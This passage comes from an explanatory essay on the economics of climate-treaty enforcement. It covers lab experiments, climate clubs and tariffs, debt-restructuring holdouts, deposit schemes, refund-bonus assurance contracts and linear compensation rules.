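The chips had the same costs and returns as in the threshold experiments, and each student had five cheap and fifteen expensive chips. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the probability of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. Between 50 and 100, giving an expensive chip cost a student €1 and was worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to that student.

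The students chose a group target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

Reviews raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. The review in which students knew that they would receive grades at the end increased contributions the most, by 19%. The average probability of disaster fell from 84% to 62%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The other two reviews had no clear effect on contributions.

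Free-riders did a lot of damage. Only one of the 11 most successful groups included a student who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six groups that were certain to suffer the disaster averaged 1.7 such students each. Other students saw how little these students had given and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

A poor grade from four anonymous strangers is a weak penalty, and a government whose voters care about the climate might have more to lose from a bad review. But the students could compare contributions exactly, while governments state their pledges in different units and against different baselines, which makes it harder to tell who is doing less than their share.

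### Why groups avoid the design that works

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) found that many groups avoid a treaty with a tipping point if it looks second best. Groups of five students voted four times on which of two games to play, with five rounds of play between votes.

The ordinary game was a prisoner's dilemma in which contributing cost a student 5 and gave every member 2. Everyone got 10 if all contributed and 5 if nobody did. In the tipping game, students who did not contribute got 5 and no share of the benefits. One version of this game added an extra cost of 2 for contributors, so everyone got 8 if all contributed. A student then earned more by contributing if at least three others did too.

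When the tipping game had no extra cost, 11 of 20 groups chose it immediately, and the other nine switched at the second vote. When players could earn at most 8 each in the tipping game, all 20 groups started with the ordinary game, and ten never left it. Contributions in the ordinary game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Groups still playing it in the final five rounds earned about 5.5 per person, while groups in the tipping game soon earned the full 8.

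Groups that cooperated fairly well in the ordinary game were less likely to leave it, so their early success cost them money. The ten groups that stayed might also have been bad at coordinating. In another version, 20 groups had to try both games before voting. Five failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it, but the other 15 each chose it at least once.

Tankers used to flush oily ballast water into the sea, and for more than fifty years governments tried to limit these discharges directly. This was cheaper in theory, but nobody could monitor the discharges well. In the 1970s governments switched to the MARPOL convention, which requires tankers to keep oil and ballast water apart. Ports can turn away ships that do not comply, so the new design became more valuable to shipowners as more ports required it. More than 99% of oil now travels in ships that meet the standard, according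 to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*.

### The climate club

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a much broader penalty. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, using a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

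A small tariff, unlike retaliating with more pollution, usually benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members therefore have a selfish reason to carry out a threat to impose one.

Nordhaus calculated what the United States would gain or lose if all other rich countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

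| | US stays out | US joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States an extra 11.6 in emission cuts and save it only 3.4 in climate damage. With a 4% tariff, it would lose 15.6 in trade by staying out and gain 36.7 by joining. Most of the trade benefit comes from taxing the countries still outside, so it would shrink as they joined. But even if the United States were the only outsider, a 2% tariff would cost it about 10, slightly more than the net 8.2 it would save by not joining.

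Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions, each acting in its own interest, under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. When he started from the original membership of the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade penalty, the agreement collapsed every time.

At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve at least 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, except at the highest tariff rates. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at $100 that the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club demanded only $50.

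The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of joining grows much faster than the penalty for staying out. In Nordhaus's model, raising the price from $25 to $100 increases the cut in emissions from 18% to 72%, which costs about sixteen times as much, but the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. A lower discount rate makes this problem worse because it raises the estimated damage from each tonne, and so the price the club should charge, without increasing the harm from lost trade.

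### Unequal costs

The same tariff and carbon price suit some countries better than others. When the worldwide damage from emissions is $25 a tonne, Nordhaus estimates that South Africa would prefer a carbon price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. South Africa's economy depends heavily on coal, so it must choose between expensive emissions cuts and expensive tariffs. It joined in 45% of the simulations that had a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada.

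The Montreal Protocol used payments to deal with this problem, but Nordhaus leaves them out of his club because he thinks they would make it unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining never ends. He would instead excuse the poorest countries until their incomes rise. His objection is strongest when countries can keep reopening the division. They have less to fight over when a fund has fixed rules and a limited purpose, such as replacing CFCs.

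### Retaliation

Nordhaus also assumes that countries would first change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that countries outside the club would obey the ban, since imposing tariffs in return would be their best response.

Suppose the outsiders in the twenty-country example charge members the same tariff in return, so that a member also loses 0.5 for each country still outside. With m other members, joining now brings a country

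0.5m − 0.5(19 − m) − 3 = m − 12.5.

The tipping point rises from six other members to thirteen. Barrett and Dannenberg proved that with retaliation, any tipping point is more than half of the other countries. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not is safer staying out.

They tested this on 80 groups of five students. Each group could link trade to a common project, so that contributors and non-contributors would put tariffs on each other. In some groups, one vote was enough to create the link, and each student could then choose whether to contribute. In others, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it reached the tipping point, and the students who had voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds.

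| | One vote is enough | Link takes effect only at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Trade worth a lot (tipping point of three) | 19 of 20 groups tried it; 15 coordinated well | 19 of 20 tried it; almost all coordinated well |
| Trade worth little (tipping point of four) | All 20 tried it; fewer than half coordinated | About 15 of 20 tried it and coordinated |

A failed attempt at linking could leave a group worse off than not linking at all. In the version with valuable trade, a group in which only two students contributed after linking earned an average of 11.8 each in that round. They would have earned 17 each if they had left trade alone and nobody had contributed. The minimum participation rule made groups slower to try linking, but it protected them from this outcome, and they earned more overall.

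A club that only a few countries launch is therefore risky, even if a large one would succeed. Barrett had also warned earlier, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), that severe trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus shares some of this concern. He presents the club as an illustration rather than a ready-made treaty, and says that governments should link trade to climate only if the benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

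### Border charges and smaller treaties

The European Union has chosen a milder measure. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad, which gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for its own emissions market. Russia challenged the European charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India has also objected to it.

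Nordhaus expected such charges to do little to increase membership, because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. American coal plants, for example, were a major source of emissions, but the United States exported less than 1% of its electricity. A country can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge protects European producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, but by itself it gives other countries a much weaker incentive to join than a tariff on all their exports would.

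Barrett would rather supplement the Paris Agreement with smaller treaties, each covering one gas or industry. Governments made a start in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Its trade restrictions begin only after enough countries have joined, according to the Institute of Directors. American chemical companies and Republican senators pressed the first Trump administration to join, and the Senate later approved the amendment with support from both parties.

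Barrett's other candidates include shipping, aluminium, electric cars and electricity transmission. Falling technology costs would help by lowering the tipping point. If joining cost 2 instead of 3 in the twenty-country example, it would be worthwhile once four countries had joined, or twelve with retaliation. Barrett is not convinced that such treaties could keep warming within the Paris limits, but he thinks they are the best chance available.

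## Deposits, conditional promises and majority rules against holdouts

A minimum participation rule keeps a single country from blocking a treaty, but many agreements need everyone's consent. *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2016) lists urban redevelopment, patent licensing, company takeovers and debt restructuring among the deals that holdouts delay or block, even when everyone could gain.

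### Voting on a debt

Suppose a government owes 100 to each of ten lenders but can pay no more than 650 in total. It offers each lender 60. If one refuses and keeps its original claim, the government owes 9 × 60 + 100 = 640, which it can still pay, so the refuser gets 100. If two refuse, the government owes 680, so it defaults and each lender recovers, say, 30. Every lender would like to be the only one who refuses, which makes this a game of chicken.

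A clause that lets the holders of 75% of the debt bind the rest removes the reward for holding out. A lender who votes no gets 60 if the others pass the offer and 30 if they don't, and can no longer get 100. Anyone who prefers 60 to 30 should therefore vote yes.

A majority vote can impose losses on lenders who oppose the settlement. A lender who rightly thinks that the government could afford 80 loses 20 when the majority settles for 60. The majority may also have motives that the minority doesn't share, for example if it consists of local banks that the government regulates. A higher voting threshold protects the minority better, but it also makes blocking a settlement cheaper. At a threshold of 75%, an investor needs just over a quarter of the votes to block one.

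Greece's debt restructuring in 2012 is a useful test because the same debtor made similar offers under different voting rules. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, and parliament passed an act that let two-thirds of the voting holders, counted across all these bonds, bind everyone else. Most of the bonds under foreign law required a separate vote for each issue. Investors blocked the deal in many of those votes, and Greece kept paying them in full.

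Argentina shows how long a holdout can last without such a clause. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the debt eventually accepted new bonds worth far less. A few investment funds refused and sued in New York. They won an order that stopped Argentina from paying the new bonds unless it also paid the funds, and in 2016 they settled for much more than the other lenders had received. Since 2014, many new government bonds have allowed a single vote across all bond issues, which makes a blocking share much more expensive to buy.

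An investor accepts the voting clause by buying the bond, but such a clause binds a country only if the country has agreed to it. A country that wants to hold out can therefore refuse to take part in the vote.

### Bargaining among those who turn up

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that truly voluntary bargaining has two stages. People first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

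Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 3 from a drain that costs 10. Anyone may come to a meeting, and those who come will build the drain and share its cost if that benefits them. At least four people must come for this to happen. If exactly four come, each pays 2.5 and is left with a gain of 0.5, while the six who stay at home gain the full 3. None of the four regrets coming, because three people would not build the drain, but each would rather be one of the six.

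If the neighbours can't settle in advance who will go, each might decide at random. In the equilibrium where all ten are equally likely to attend, each goes with a probability of about 13%, and they build the drain only 3% of the time, although it is worth three times its cost. Attending benefits each of them so little that this equilibrium disappears if going to the meeting costs just 0.01. The only equilibrium left in which all ten behave alike is for everybody to stay at home.

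In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. Paltseva and Ellingsen reach a more general result in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. In their model, two parties who can contract freely always reach an efficient outcome, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, sometimes every equilibrium that the researchers consider plausible is inefficient. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that this can happen even if the group can exclude outsiders from what it builds, because some people do better by staying away while the others build and negotiating for access afterwards.

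### Paying a deposit first

In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2009) propose that parties pay a deposit before they contribute. If everyone pays, each party gets its deposit back when it contributes its agreed share, and loses it otherwise. If anyone refuses, those who paid get their deposits back and all parties are free to contribute or not, as before.

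Suppose five parties have each agreed to contribute 10 units to a project. Each unit costs its giver 1 and brings every party 0.4. A party that keeps its 10 units saves 10 and loses 4 in benefits, so it gains 6 by cheating. A deposit of 7 is enough to change its mind:

| | The other four contribute | Nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and recover the deposit | 10 | −6 |
| Keep the 10 units and lose the deposit | 9 | −7 |

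Once everyone has paid, contributing is best whatever the others do. In general, if a unit costs a party a and brings it b, and its agreed share is c, the deposit must be larger than

(a − b)c.

The first stage has to fail unless everybody pays a deposit. If the scheme went ahead with four depositors, they would gain 6 each, while the fifth party would gain 16 by staying out, compared with 10 by joining. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the fifth party gains nothing by staying out, because nobody contributes.

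This rule works only if the parties believe it will be kept. After one party has refused, the other four would still gain 6 each by going ahead without it, and a party that expects them to do so will refuse. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), an earlier version, fixes the rules and the shares in advance, so its parties cannot reopen the deal, whereas real negotiators would be tempted to.

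Nobody paying a deposit is also an equilibrium. A party that expects someone else to refuse neither gains nor loses by paying, since it will get its money back. If the fund keeps a small fee, paying when someone else refuses becomes slightly costly, and the only equilibria left are that all pay or that none do.

The scheme's main attraction is that nobody has to collect a fine from a sovereign state, because a neutral body such as the World Bank would already hold the money. That body would only have to resist demands to return it. The scheme could also require each party to prove that it had contributed.

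The deposit ties up money. In the example, a party with a budget of 10 can contribute at most 6.25, because it must set aside 3.75 as a deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into yearly steps and using the returned deposits for the next step. Each deposit secures one step by itself, so this can work even in a round that everyone knows is the last.

### Promises that bind only if others promise

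Crowdfunding sites typically work like Admati and Perry's subscription game, in which people pay only if the pledges reach the target. Economists call this an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains its strengths and weaknesses with a town that must build a dike six feet high before a flood. A resident may refuse to help because he expects too few others to come, which would waste his effort, or because he expects the others to finish the dike without him. If work starts only when enough people have signed up, he no longer risks wasting his effort, but he can still free-ride unless the contract requires everyone to sign.

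But everyone refusing is still an equilibrium. A resident who expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by signing, so he will stay at home if signing means a walk to the town hall. Tabarrok's solution is to pay signers a bonus if the contract fails.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a simple case, in which ten people would each gain $100 from a project and would pay $80 each for it. Suppose all ten must sign, signing takes $1 worth of trouble, and the organiser offers a bonus of $5. One person's choice then looks like this:

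| | At least one other person refuses | All nine others sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Sign an ordinary assurance contract | −$1 | $19 |
| Sign a contract with the bonus | $4 | $19 |

With the bonus, signing is each person's best choice whatever the others do. Pessimism no longer spreads, because a person who expects the contract to fail should sign to collect the $5. The organiser risks at most $45 and pays nothing if everyone signs.

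The bonus helps less if the project doesn't need everyone to sign. If nine signatures are enough, the nine pay about $89 each and the tenth person gets the project free. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible free-rider, and the bonus doesn't help people choose among them.

An organiser also has to guess how much people value the project. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that people have a selfish interest in understating that value. Tabarrok analyses a case where values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the organiser knows only that range. In a large group, the most profitable contract requires about half the people to sign, and it fails half the time, even if the project costs nothing to produce.

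The bonus has nevertheless helped in laboratory tests. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) had groups of ten pledge money in two-minute campaigns for projects that were all worth funding. Without a bonus, 44% of campaigns succeeded, compared with 61% when every pledge earned a 20% bonus if the campaign failed.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which the same economists tested the bonus against holdouts. Owners of separate assets decided whether to sell to a buyer who needed several of them, and those who held out could earn more if enough others sold. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the required number nearly twice as often.

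Refunds alone may do little to increase contributions. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly. But contributions in that game had some value even below the threshold, so people had less reason to fear wasting their money.

Someone also has to back the bonus, and it is not obvious who would do so for a climate treaty. For smaller projects, the risk to the backer can be useful. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that offering a bonus can signal a good project, plausibly because an organiser who expects to fail can't afford to offer one.

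Parties can also promise to match one another's contributions. In the five-party project above, a party that gives one unit gets back only 0.4. If each of the other four has promised to add 0.375 units for every unit the party gives, the project receives 2.5 units and the party gets back exactly 1. At any higher matching rate, giving is profitable. Joel Guttman showed in 1978 that parties who first choose their matching rates and then their contributions can reach an efficient total, because each offers to match in order to draw more from the rest. The promises must be binding, which a deposit could ensure, because a party would rather not pay its match once the others have contributed.

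### Obligations that grow with each shortfall

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, rely on future contributions instead of deposits. Under their rule, called linear compensation, a party that contributes too little in one period owes more in the next, while the others owe less:

new obligation = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

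They illustrate it with three gardeners, Alice, Berta and Celia, who share their harvest equally. Suppose each should contribute 10 units a year and the factor is 1.5. Berta contributes only 4, so her shortfall is 6, which is 4 above the group's average of 2. Next year she owes 10 + 4 × 1.5 = 16. The other two, whose shortfalls are 2 below the average, owe 10 − 2 × 1.5 = 7 each. If all three comply, everyone owes 10 again the year after.

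Suppose that, at the target of 30, one more unit would cost its giver 3 and bring each gardener 1. Berta gains at most 12 by falling short, because she saves 18 and loses 6 in benefits. The 6 extra units next year cost her at least 18, so she loses by cheating if her discount factor δ is above two thirds. When all parties benefit equally, any compensation factor above 1/δ is large enough to deter cheating.

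Berta might simply ignore the larger obligation. If she gives 4 every year, her shortfall grows because it is measured against what she now owes:

| Year | Berta owes | Berta gives | Alice and Celia each give | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

She never saves more than 18 a year compared with complying, but her lost benefits rise from 6 in the first year to 24 in the fourth and keep rising. At a discount factor of 0.95, she has a strong cumulative incentive to comply. Alice and Celia never have to threaten to stop permanently, since each year they respond only to the last shortfall.

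The rule also resists renegotiation. After a shortfall, the obligations still add up to 30, the best total for the group, so no change can benefit all three. Alice and Celia would lose by forgiving Berta, because they would have to give 10 again instead of 7. Under permanent retaliation, by contrast, everybody would gain by forgiving the offender.

The Kyoto Protocol had a different penalty. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, but other countries' obligations did not fall. Total cuts would have exceeded the amount that was best for the group, so every country would have had a reason to agree to relax them. A country that never made up its shortfall also faced no further consequence.

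### When the future is short

Heitzig and colleagues show that a larger factor can make up for impatience, provided parties' contributions have no upper or lower limit. The table shows what the smallest sufficient factor would require after Berta's first shortfall of 6.

| Discount factor | Smallest sufficient factor | Berta owes | Alice and Celia each owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
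| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | −10 |

In a climate agreement, a country with a negative obligation emits more than it would with no climate policy. This works against the agreement's purpose, and a country cannot raise its emissions indefinitely. A yearly chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. In a known last year, no discount factor is large enough to sustain cooperation, because no later obligation can rise, and cooperation therefore fails in earlier years too.

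Heitzig and colleagues also study a version in which contributions can't fall below a set minimum. For n identical parties that can't contribute less than zero, with constant benefits and steadily rising marginal costs, their condition guarantees that the rule works if

δ > 1 − 1/n.

Three parties need a discount factor above 0.67, twenty need one above 0.95, and 190 need one above about 0.995, which is a discount rate of roughly 0.5% per period. Countries with a discount rate of 5% a year would meet that last threshold if they adjusted their obligations monthly, but not if they did so annually. Fast and accurate emissions data could therefore matter as much as patience.

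In a simulation with 12 world regions, two-year periods and a discount rate of 2% a year, none of the 4,095 possible groups of regions could profit by cheating under one compromise on how to share the gains. When the gains were equal for every person in the world, some groups of industrialised regions could profit. Under a different assumption about how emissions trading divides the costs, several such groups could profit with either way of sharing. The rule also takes the targets as given, so parties can still hold out over them.

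### Paying people to join early

Payments can bring in parties that would otherwise lose by joining, but they can also give everyone a reason to wait for a better offer. A party that is offered 10 to join now and expects an offer of 12 next year will wait unless its annual discount rate is above 20%.

The same problem arises when a developer buys land one plot at a time. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, note that people usually blame holdouts on high transaction costs or the power sellers gain once they know the project's size. To see how much being last can be worth, suppose a developer needs three plots for a project worth 100, and each plot is worth 20 to its owner. Buyer and seller split the gains from each sale equally, and plots the developer has already bought are useless without the rest.

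The last owner can then get 60, leaving the developer 40. The developer expects this, so after paying the second owner 30 it would keep only 10. The first plot is therefore worth only 10 to the developer, which is less than its owner would accept, so the project never starts. If the developer instead offers each owner 30 on condition that all three sell, nobody gains by being last.

An organiser can also pay the earliest members the most. Ilya Segal analysed offers of this kind in 2003, in work on strategies of "divide and conquer". In the earlier example of a treaty with tariffs, joining brings a country 0.5 a year for each country already in, minus 3. The organiser could offer the first country slightly more than 3 a year, the second slightly more than 2.5, and so on down to the sixth. Each would then join even if it expected no more countries to follow, and from the seventh on, countries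 need almost no payment. The total is a little over 10.5 a year, compared with 60 for paying all twenty countries enough to join alone. (If the countries decided one after another in public, and trusted one another to see what was coming, the first would need no payment.)

A guarantee could cost even less. The organiser would promise to cover any loss a member made by joining, plus a token amount. It would owe about 6 a year if only three or four countries joined, and almost nothing once seven had. Like Tabarrok's bonus, the guarantee costs most when too few join. But it works only because each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. With the three plots of land, each sale gives the remaining owners more bargaining power, so the lowest offers come first and every owner wants to wait.

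In one version of Cason and colleagues' crowdfunding experiment, only pledges made in the first minute earned the 20% bonus if the campaign failed. Campaigns succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 61% when all pledges earned the bonus and 44% when there was no bonus. Limiting the bonus to early pledges therefore worked at least as well and cost less. It also avoided a rush of last-minute pledges, which could go wrong when people misjudged what others would do.

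People kept contributing in the second minute, after the bonus had expired. In theory, if people look only at how much money is still missing, an early pledge to a refundable campaign shouldn't make success more likely, because those who have already pledged have less reason to give again. Cason and colleagues think early pledges help because people take them as a sign that others are willing to cooperate. Benjamin Franklin similarly advised fundraisers to start with the people who were sure to give and then show everyone else the list of those who had given.

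### Paying poorer members to do more

*Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested continuing payments with 840 students in Beijing. Most played a version of the collective-risk game in groups of six. One rich player had five times as much money as each of the five poor players, but paid two or three times as much per unit of emission cuts. If a group missed the target, the risk of loss was 50% or 70%.

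In half of the groups, the rich player could also pay into a fund each round. The poor players shared that round's payment in proportion to their cuts, so a player who waited got none of it as long as others made cuts.

| | Without the fund | With the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 13 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Average cuts, as a share of the target | 82% | 98% |
| Share of starting money that poor players kept | 38% | 79% |
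| Share of starting money that rich players kept | 25% | 28% |

Part of the gain comes from making the cuts where they are cheapest. In one version, the rich player started with 120 and each of the five poor players with 24, and the target was 90 units. If all six spent half their money, the rich player's 60 would buy only 30 units. If that 60 went into the fund instead, the poor players could make those 30 units for 30 and share the remaining 30. The rich player would be no worse off, and each poor player would end up with 18 instead of 12.

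The students mostly behaved this way. Rich players put their money into the fund rather than into their own cuts, and poor players cut more when the fund was larger. But many groups finished close to the target. Of the 42 successful groups, 26 beat it by no more than about 5%, and 6 of the 18 that failed missed it by a similarly small margin.

The players also knew exactly where the threshold was, and each group had only one rich player, who could not leave it to someone else to pay for the fund. Dong and colleagues ran further sessions with two rich players and ten poor ones. The fund still helped, but coordination became harder because each rich player could wait for the other to pay.
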